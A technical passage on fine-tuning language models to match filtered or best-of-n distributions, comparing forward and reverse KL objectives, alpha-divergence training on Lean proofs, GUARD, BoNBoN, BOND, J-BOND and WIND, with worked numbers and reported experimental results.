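The entropy H doesn't depend on the trained model, so this training minimises the KL divergence on the right. Researchers call it the forward KL when the target comes first, as here, and the reverse KL when the model comes first. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining and ordinary supervised fine-tuning also minimise a forward KL, with the training data as the target.

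### What each direction penalises

Let p_θ be the trained model's own acceptance rate, and π_θ,acc its distribution after filtering. The identity behind the earlier minimum-KL proof, applied to the trained model, splits the forward KL into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{acc}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\log\frac{1}{p_\theta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{acc}}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta,\text{acc}})$$

The first part penalizes failures, and it is small. It equals 0.105 nats for a model that fails 10% of the time. The second part penalizes changes in the proportions among acceptable outputs, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for any one of them approaches zero. Training on accepted samples therefore spreads probability over every accepted kind of output, even if the model then fails more often.

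Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with three outputs, where the first and third are correct and the target gives each of those two a probability of one half. A model with probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 fails 34% of the time, and its forward KL is 0.416 nats. A model with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 fails 10% of the time but has a higher forward KL, 0.570 nats, because it gives the third output too little probability.

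The reverse KL is an average over the model's own outputs, so a correct output that the model never produces adds nothing to it. A model that always returned the first output would have a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and an infinite forward KL. But any chance of failure makes the reverse KL infinite, because the target gives failing outputs zero probability. Minimising the reverse KL therefore requires a softer target that gives failing outputs some probability.

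If the model can match the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the choice between them affects only how training reaches that point. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that the two optima can differ when the model can't match the target.

Kim and colleagues prove that a language model sometimes cannot match the filtered distribution exactly. Suppose the base model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a quick check accepts only correct solutions. After filtering, a puzzle has positive probability only if it is solvable. If a language model had exactly this distribution, we could tell whether a puzzle is solvable from the probabilities the model gives to the puzzle's tokens. Standard language models compute those probabilities in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can tell which NP-hard puzzles are solvable.

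### Samples per prompt and repeated rounds

Filtering leaves more training examples for easy prompts. If 90% of outputs pass on one prompt and 1% on another, equal numbers of draws give the easy prompt 90 times as many examples. Training then minimises an average of the prompts' forward KLs weighted by acceptance rate. Keeping the same number of accepted outputs for every prompt gives all prompts equal weight. The target for each prompt is still its filtered distribution, but a model of limited capacity will then fit the hard prompts better and the easy ones worse. Removing duplicate answers does change the target within a prompt, because common and rare answers then count equally.

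Developers can also repeat the procedure, using the newly trained model to generate the next set of outputs. If the steps are small, this amounts to reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, which raises the average acceptance rate. If each prompt contributes the same number of accepted outputs, the procedure instead raises the average logarithm of the acceptance rate, which is the objective of a method called MaxRL. Huang, Yan and colleagues show that the two methods update the model in the same direction for any one prompt but weight prompts differently. MaxRL gives a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate 100 times the weight that ordinary reinforcement learning does.

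If the model is trained perfectly, a second round with the same pass-or-fail check has the same target as the first, because training preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. If the threshold is a quantile that the developer recalculates each round, the target changes. For example, keeping the top tenth twice leaves the top hundredth of the original distribution.

Even if the check stays fixed, sampling errors build up over rounds of training. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely correct answers, and each round trains the model to match the proportions in ten accepted samples exactly. The chance that two answers sampled from the model differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% to 17% after ten rounds. If one answer is missing from a round's accepted samples, the model never produces it again.

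Huang, Yan and colleagues prove a more general result for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples. Each step leaves the expected probabilities almost unchanged, but the expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along the step. A single step can still raise entropy if it draws unusual outputs. The result holds even when every output gets a reward of −1, even though that training penalises the most common outputs most often. To counter the fall in entropy, they propose penalising only changes in the distribution among correct outputs, so that the model can still raise its share of correct ones.

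### Reinforcement learning as the penalty vanishes

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. With a pass-or-fail reward v(y), it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[v(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi)$$

The best possible distribution for this objective is the exponential tilt, and maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL between the model and the tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how β determines the tilt's share of passing outputs, μ:

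$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. A fixed β therefore produces different pass rates on different prompts, and the value that raises one prompt's pass rate from 10% to 90% raises another's from 1% to only 45%. For this reason, Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate μ and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of the base model's pass rate.

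As β approaches zero, the tilt approaches the filtered distribution. The total variation distance between them equals the tilt's share of failures, 1 − μ, which is 0.04% when p = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The tilt also keeps the base model's odds between any two correct outputs at every value of β, so when reinforcement learning makes correct answers less varied, the target alone can't be the reason.

Dymetman attributes the loss to the reverse KL combined with a model that can't represent the target. For two candidate models with passing shares μ₁ and μ₂ and divergences D₁ and D₂ from the base model, the second scores higher by

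$$(\mu_2-\mu_1)-\beta\,(D_2-D_1)$$

At β = 0.01, raising the pass rate by one percentage point offsets one extra nat of divergence. A model can easily pass almost every time by memorising one correct answer, but reproducing all correct answers in the right proportions is much harder. Some developers use β = 0, which gives a model that repeats a single correct answer the same score as the filtered distribution.

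A small example shows the collapse with exact calculations. Outputs are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
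| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives the six other passing sequences a combined 49%. The trained model drops these six because it can pass reliably only by copying the previous digit. Minimising the forward KL with the same restricted model preserves much more variety, but the result passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. Neither direction of the KL gives a good imitation of the filtered distribution in this case.

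Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse. Dymetman reports that gradient ascent still collapses at small β when the model can represent the target, because the early steps mostly increase the pass rate. The capacity argument is also only qualitative for large language models, since nobody knows how closely a modern model can represent a typical filtered distribution.

### Distributional policy gradients

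A method that minimises the forward KL needs samples from the target. Threshold rejection supplies exact samples from the filtered distribution, although it needs many draws for each accepted sample when the acceptance rate is low. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable, which is too strong for the filtered distribution.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, reduce that cost by sampling from an improving model instead of the base model:

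1. Draw outputs from a sampling model q, which starts as a copy of the base model.
2. Give each failing output a weight of zero and each passing output a weight of π(y)/q(y).
3. Raise the trained model's log probability of each output in proportion to its weight.
4. If the trained model is now closer to the target than q is, replace q with it, and go back to step 1.

The weights correct for sampling from q instead of the base model. If q produces a particular correct answer three times as often as the base model does, each copy of that answer counts a third as much. On average, the updates point in the same direction as training on the filter's own samples, but more of the draws pass the filter as q improves. This method, called a distributional policy gradient, also keeps drawing new outputs, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of accepted samples can overfit to them.

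Khalifa and colleagues tested the distributional method on GPT-2 with 17 constraints, such as including a given word or satisfying a sentiment classifier. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty achieved slightly higher rewards, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. When the constraint was "very positive" text, two sentences made up 80% of 10,000 samples from the model trained by reinforcement learning. One of them was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The distributional method avoided this repetition, but its models still sometimes broke the constraints.

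The same framework can set a target for a whole collection of outputs, which a threshold on individual outputs can't do. One model wrote biographies of women 7.4% of the time. After it was trained towards a target of 50%, it did so about 36% of the time.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a large family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. For each divergence, training works like reinforcement learning with a pseudo-reward that depends on the ratio of an output's target probability to its current probability under the model. The pseudo-reward is the ratio itself for the forward KL and, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the ratio for the reverse KL.

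The forward KL gives a very large reward to a correct output that the model has almost stopped producing. This preserves variety in the outputs, but it also makes training noisy because a few rare samples dominate the updates. On tasks that required a particular word, Go and colleagues found that training on the forward KL led to a higher forward KL than training on any of the alternatives.

Across the tasks tested, the reverse KL gave the best compliance and the least variety, while the forward KL gave the worst compliance and the most variety. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, was a good compromise. When a correct output is 1,000 times less likely under the model than under the target, the Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward is about 6, compared with 1,000 for the forward KL.

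Go and colleagues also tested a target that the model could represent exactly. When trained on the reverse KL, the model lost entropy sharply at first, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This fits the view that limited capacity causes lasting collapse, although Dymetman's calculations show that the early loss can also persist.

### The alpha-divergence method

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with one setting, α, that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. Their target is the filtered distribution, π(y)/p for correct answers. The acceptance rate p differs between prompts and has to come from samples. From N draws of the current model, the estimate is

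$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(y_i)\,v(y_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i)}$$

The pseudo-reward for an output is then

$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{\pi(y)\,v(y)}{\hat p\,\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\ M\right)$$

where M = 10 is a cap that limits the influence of rare outputs. Training subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other draws for the same prompt. If every draw fails, the differences are all zero and the prompt has no effect on that step.

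The table gives the pseudo-reward in four cases, assuming that the estimate of p is exact.

| Output | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, 16 times commoner than in the target | −0.94 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| Correct, as common as in the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 16 times rarer than in the target | 10 (capped) | 7 | 0.003 |

At α = 0.999, all correct answers have nearly the same pseudo-reward, so the method is close to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the model produces far too often is treated almost like a mistake, while one it produces too rarely gets a large reward.

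The experiments estimated p from four draws per problem. Using 128 draws from the base model instead gave no clear benefit. If the estimate comes from the same four draws as the rewards, the ratios inside the formula average 1 and none can exceed 4, so the cap of 10 has no effect. The cap matters only when a separate estimate of p allows larger ratios.

### Accuracy and coverage on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and held out 200 of about 10,000 solvable problems for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using four attempts at each of 128 problems.

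The main comparison was with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Plain GRPO had no KL penalty, and the version with a bonus for unlikely proofs had a very small one (β = 0.001). The table compares success on a single attempt (pass@1) with success on at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256).

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
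|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO was much better on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts. α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of all the methods, and α = 0.999 generally matched or beat GRPO. Between those two values, raising α mostly increased accuracy and reduced coverage.

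The differences in coverage are small. Of the 200 test problems, the model trained with α = 0.25 solved four more than the base model and three more than GRPO with the KL penalty. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as the model trained with α = 0.9. The results are better evidence that the choice of divergence controls the trade-off than that this method is the only good way to control it.

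The proofs also became less varied as accuracy rose. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the lemmas each model chose in its proofs. It was 4.14 nats for the base model, 3.87 for α = 0.25, 2.60 for GRPO and 2.54 for α = 0.999. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times in a row. The GRPO and α = 0.999 models made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they failed to solve a number of hard problems within 256 attempts that the base model could sometimes solve. The α = 0.25 model failed on only three such problems.

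None of the trained models came close to the filtered distribution, which would succeed on every attempt at a solvable problem. With β = 0.1, for example, the ideal distribution would solve a problem with a 1% base success rate 99.6% of the time if the penalty applies to whole outputs, but the trained model averaged 60.7%. The test problems were new to the model and training was short, so the results probably reflect the path of training as much as the optimum of each objective. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the path matters and suggest an experiment that raises α gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, that would show that the path matters.

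They also report that training without the cap is unstable when α is 0.5 or below, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. The method may not work as well on other tasks, such as programming, or with larger models.

### Adding a final filter

Fine-tuning cannot guarantee that every output passes. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Kim and colleagues point out that any output the base model could produce therefore remains possible after fine-tuning, although it may become very rare. Masking forbidden tokens can enforce some rules, but it distorts the distribution, as the example of the banned word "malaria" showed.

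Their solution, GUARD, applies threshold rejection to the trained model. Every returned output then satisfies the check, and the trained model's higher acceptance rate keeps the number of draws low. The returned outputs follow π_θ,acc, which differs from the base model's filtered distribution if training has changed the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs.

By the identity given earlier, the forward KL is the sum of log(1/p_θ), which determines the average number of draws, and the distortion that remains after filtering. Lowering the forward KL to 1 nat therefore guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 37% and a distortion of at most 1 nat. This makes forward KL a natural training objective when the outputs will be filtered, because the filter removes the failures that this training leaves.

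Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain the model that supplies the draws:

- fine-tuning on accepted samples from the base model
- distributional policy gradients
- a prompt that asks the base model to satisfy the constraint

Fine-tuning soon stopped producing gains. When the task was to include the word "amazing", the base model passed 0.23% of the time, so 800,000 draws would supply only about 1,840 accepted examples. Prompting raised the acceptance rate without training, but it changed what the model wrote. The word clustered near the start of the text, and the average similarity in meaning between samples was 0.488, compared with 0.365 for the exact filter.

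The best results came from starting with the prompted model and training it by distributional policy gradients. The acceptance rate rose to 41.6%, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted sample from 435 to 2.4. For the stories that had to end happily, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, reducing the average from 200 draws to 3.3. The trained model's samples for "amazing" had an average similarity of 0.372, close to that of the exact filter's samples.

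Training that uses 800,000 draws saves draws overall once users have requested about 1,850 outputs with the word "amazing", not counting the computation for the training updates. For a constraint that comes up only a few times, plain rejection sampling takes less computation and samples from the filtered distribution exactly.

Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining distortion. One method, independent Metropolis–Hastings, moves between passing outputs so that their distribution converges to the exact filtered distribution. Each move takes at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD, and convergence was too slow to be practical.

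A final filter also needs a checker that works when the model answers a user. Lean can check new proofs, but an answer key used to grade mathematics answers during training doesn't cover new questions. Without a key, the user has to rely on the trained model alone or on a less reliable check.

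## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n outputs for every answer it returns, and distillation trains a model to match that quality with a single output. A model that imitated best-of-64 perfectly would win 98.5% of comparisons with fresh base-model outputs on the scorer's ranking. The target distribution multiplies the base probability of an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. But a scorer gives a reward rather than a rank, so each method has to estimate ranks or avoid using them.

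### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method, which needs no ranks, is to draw n outputs for each prompt and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. The selected outputs are exact samples from the best-of-n distribution, so fine-tuning on them minimises the forward KL divergence from that distribution to the trained model. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model would match the distribution.

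With realistic amounts of data, the gain can be small. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight samples, it improved only slightly. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also failed to get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence this way.

A likely reason is that winners look much like the model's other outputs. When a model starts training on random samples of its own text, the average update is zero, so a model trained on winners can learn only from how they differ from random samples. For best-of-8, that difference is 1.2 nats per answer, or 0.012 nats per token in a 100-token answer, so most of each update is noise.

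### Learning from the best and worst outputs

The method that Gui and colleagues propose, BoNBoN, gets more from the same draws by also using the lowest-scoring output. It looks at the log odds of the best output against the worst, and at how much training has raised them above the base model's. An exact best-of-n distribution raises them by (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u_best is −1/n, and the average of log u_worst is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so the average rise is

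$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8, the gap in log-probability between the best and worst responses should rise by 18.2 nats relative to the reference model. Training penalises the squared difference between this target and the actual rise for each pair, so it doesn't require estimating ranks or tuning a KL penalty.

Gui and colleagues present best-of-n as the distribution that minimises this loss, which isn't quite right. The constant is the average rise under best-of-n, but the loss pushes every pair towards it, while the rise under best-of-n varies from pair to pair. For n = 2 the constant is 1 nat, and best-of-2 has an average loss of 1. Tilting the base distribution by exp(2u) gives the lowest possible loss, 1/3. The mistake matters little, because an exponential tilt by rank gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The exp(2u) tilt has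 a win rate of 65.7% at 0.152 nats, compared with 66.7% at 0.193 nats for best-of-2.

A more practical problem is that a model can minimize the loss by making both the best and worst outputs less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to shift to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best outputs, which keeps their probability up.

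The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and sampled eight outputs per prompt for two tasks, chat and summarising Reddit posts. Gui and colleagues also trained models with DPO and IPO, two common methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. On the chat prompts, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, close to the 88.9% of exact best-of-8, with little change in average response length. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates gave much longer responses, in some cases nearly twice the original length. Training DPO and IPO on the same best and worst outputs as BoNBoN didn't bring them level with it. The same reward model ranked the training outputs and scored the results, so the experiments don't test what happens when the reward model is wrong.

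### Rewarding the logarithm of the rank

Amini and colleagues minimise the reverse KL instead, so the method has to know how likely best-of-n would be to return each of the trained model's own outputs. Apart from a constant, and a correction for repeated draws that hardly matters for long outputs, training maximises

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log u(y)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi)$$

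This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the logarithm of the rank replaces the raw reward and β is 1/(n − 1). Rescaling the scorer's rewards has no effect, which is useful because reinforcement learning is often sensitive to reward scale.

The method estimates an output's rank by drawing M outputs from the base model before training and counting how many score lower. Amini and colleagues compared estimates from smaller values of M with estimates from 600 draws on 5,000 prompts. A statistical test detected a difference for 4% of prompts at M = 20 and for none at M = 250. In a smaller experiment with n = 10, even 32 draws gave competitive results.

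Because n is only a number in the formula, imitating best-of-1000 needs no more draws than imitating best-of-10. But a larger n magnifies errors in the ranks. With n = 100 and M = 200, counting one draw more or less changes the target log probability of a top output by about 0.5 nats. If no draw scores lower than an output, the estimated logarithm of its rank is minus infinity. For their summarization experiment, Amini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

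The first experiment used four methods, each at several strengths, to train a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A trained model was on the frontier if no other trained model had both a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced half of the models on the frontier, DPO produced 42%, and BoNBoN and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm applied to the raw reward, produced 4% each. With average reward in place of win rate, variational best-of-n again produced half, and PPO came second with 33%. Exact best-of-n did better than all four methods.

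The summarization experiment used n = 100 and a larger reward model to judge the results. Exact best-of-n again performed best. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and did about as well at 0.75 and 1. The experiment used only one penalty setting for PPO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### BOND

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) minimise a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The forward part is fine-tuning on winners, and the reverse part is reinforcement learning on the log rank. They tested this by training a model to write short summaries, with n = 8 and ranks estimated from 16 draws per prompt. Equal weights brought both divergences down, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. Equal weights also raised the ranks of the model's outputs about as much as the reverse KL alone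 did, and more than the forward KL alone.

The log rank rewards avoiding bad outputs more than finding excellent ones. Moving from rank 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by 0.69, while moving from 0.9 to 1 raises it by only 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more resistant to reward hacking. Using ranks should limit the effect of extremely high scores, since no output can rank above 1. But if an output is wrongly ranked at the top, a perfect imitation of best-of-n still makes it n times as common.

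### What repeated rounds do

Large values of n are awkward for BOND, because it needs winners of n draws and because errors in the ranks matter more. Sessa and colleagues avoid them by distilling a small n several times. After one exact round of best-of-n, the chance that an output has a base-model rank of at most u is uⁿ. The highest of n such outputs is at most u only if all of them are, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ. Continuing in the same way, k rounds give

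$$u^{\,n^k}$$

which is a single selection from nᵏ base-model draws. Four rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal best-of-256, but they use 16 draws per prompt instead of 256. The table follows those rounds for rewards without ties. Its last column returns to the milder example of two styles of answer, where the rarer style makes up 10% of the base model's outputs and tends to score lower.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL from previous model | KL from base model | Outputs from the base model's top 1% | Share of rarer style |
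|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.636 | 1.835 | 15% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.636 | 3.175 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 256 | 0.636 | 4.549 | 92% | 0.08% |

Each round produces a model with the same small KL divergence from the one before it. These four divergences sum to 2.5 nats, but the final model is 4.5 nats from the base model. The totals differ because each divergence is averaged over a different model's outputs. Outputs that survive four rounds also ranked near the top in the earlier rounds, each of which raised their probability by a factor of almost 4. Each later round therefore adds nearly log 4, or 1.386 nats, to the divergence from the base model.

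With threshold rejection, a second exact round with the same threshold changes nothing. Best-of-n keeps changing the model until it produces only its highest-reward outputs, because each round compares outputs with others from the current model. With a pass-or-fail reward, however, the model settles on the same distribution that threshold rejection gives. If 10% of base-model outputs pass, the failure rate falls to 66% after one round of best-of-4, 19% after two and 0.1% after three.

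Repetition also means that developers have to decide when to stop instead of choosing n in advance. In the earlier example where the top 0.1% of outputs are worthless, average true reward peaks near n = 31. Five rounds of best-of-2 reach n = 32 and an average true reward of 0.94. After five more rounds, n is 1,024 and the average true reward has fallen to 0.36.

Selection after training also multiplies n. If a model imitates best-of-16 exactly and a user then takes the best of four of its outputs, the result is best-of-64 of the original model. A value of n that was safe with the original model may therefore be too large for the distilled one.

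### A moving anchor

The practical version of BOND, called J-BOND, repeats best-of-2 continuously. It compares the model in training with an anchor, a copy that trails behind it:

1. Draw one output from the model and two from the anchor.
2. Fine-tune the model on the better of the anchor's two outputs.
3. Penalise the model's own output by log 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small step, such as 2%, towards the model's.

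Step 3's penalty replaces the log rank, which can't be estimated well from two draws. An output at rank u falls below both anchor outputs with probability (1 − u)², so its average penalty is 2.77(1 − u)². At the median, this equals the exact log-rank penalty, 0.693. At rank 0.9, it is 0.028 instead of 0.105, so step 3 does little to separate good outputs from excellent ones, and that separation comes mainly from step 2.

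J-BOND also has an optional extra penalty that limits the KL divergence between the model and the anchor. Because the anchor moves, this limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the divergence from the starting model grew linearly, which is what the theory predicts if training completes rounds of best-of-2 at a constant rate, each adding almost 0.69 nats. Moving the anchor a little at every step gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a significantly lower KL divergence. J-BOND also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths.

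Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral 7B, a comparable open model, on safety and instruction following. This compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of J-BOND.

### Repeated selection as a game

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, ask where endless repetition leads. Without any pull back to the base model, only the highest-scoring outputs survive. They also analyse a version that mixes some of the base model back in after every round, and prove that it converges to an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a distribution and earns the average log probability that its output scores at least as high as the other player's, minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. At the equilibrium,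 both players use the same distribution π\*, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,\Pr_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(y')\le r(y)\big]^{1/\beta}$$

For rewards without ties, the solution to this equation when β is above 1 is best-of-m with m = β/(β − 1), so β = 2 gives best-of-2 and β = 1.1 gives best-of-11. When β is 1 or less, the equivalent m grows without limit from round to round. Mixing in the base model therefore preserves variety only if β is above 1.

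The training method, WIND, replaces the log probability of winning with the win rate, which is easier to estimate. Its equilibrium tilts the base distribution by exp(w/β), where w is an output's win rate against the equilibrium itself. Yang and colleagues prove that this equilibrium and the log version's approach each other as β goes to zero, but their bound grows with the number of possible outputs, so it is of little use for text. Without ties, the equilibria can be far apart. At β = 0.1, the log version collapses onto the top output, while the win-rate version draws half of its outputs from the top 0.7% of the base distribution and 7% from the bottom half.

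WIND needs only two outputs per prompt in each round. Comparing them once gives a noisy estimate of the win rate, and fitting the model by squared error averages out the noise. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another method based on self-play. The table gives the results after the third round. HellaSwag tests common sense, MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade conversations out of 10.

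| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.9% | 80.9% | 65.6% | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1% | 77.4% | 65.8% | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2% | 79.3% | 65.9% | 8.20 |

WIND's one-point lead over J-BOND on GSM8K is about the size of the standard error for a test of 1,319 problems, and their MMLU scores are practically equal. The clearer advantage is that WIND spent much less time generating training data.

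### Keeping best-of-n and training the model for it

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that one round of distillation can make a model at most as good as best-of-n of the base model. They describe an alternative that keeps selection at deployment and trains the model to supply better candidates. Only one of the n outputs then has to be good, so the others can be different.

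Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. For single answers, the best policy is to always use A, which solves 60%. Drawing more answers from that model doesn't help. If a reliable checker picks from two draws, the best policy is to use A 60% of the time and B 40%. Best-of-2 then solves 76%, although a single draw from this model solves only 52%.

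Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model to maximise the average reward of the output that best-of-n selects, rather than that of a single draw. The choice of a winner isn't a smooth function of the model's parameters, so they approximate best-of-n with a differentiable tilt of the ranks.

No approximation is necessary for a pass-or-fail reward with a perfect checker. Best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's pass rate on the prompt. Its derivative is

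$$n(1-p)^{n-1}$$

which is the weight that training gives to an improvement in p. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every prompt a weight of 1. With n = 32, the weight is 23 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, 1.2 at 10%, and practically zero at 50%. Training concentrates on hard prompts because best-of-32 already solves the easy ones. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% lifts the success of best-of-32 from 28% to 48%.

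The general method can also compensate for a flawed scorer if true rewards are available during training. The scorer picks the winner, but the update depends on the winner's true reward. If the model often writes wrong answers that the scorer ranks first, their low true reward makes them less likely after the update, whereas distillation with the same scorer would make them more likely.

For Gemma 2B, this training raised best-of-32 accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 4 percentage points to 30.8%, and pass@32 by 7 points to 67%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@16 rose by 5.5 points to 67.1%. The gap between the two MATH measures is far larger than either gain. For many problems, the scorer chose a wrong answer even though the candidates included a correct one, so a better scorer might have helped more than better candidates.

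*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related approach by Balashankar and colleagues, who adjust the reward during training to account for the later selection.

Selection at deployment also lets a user switch to a new scorer without retraining the model, an advantage over distillation that Dai and Du mention. A model trained for best-of-n keeps only part of this flexibility, because the right mixture of candidates depends on n. In the example with two methods, the best share for A falls from 100% for a single draw to 60% for two draws and about 50% for 32. A user who draws once from the model trained for 32 would solve half the problems instead of 60%.
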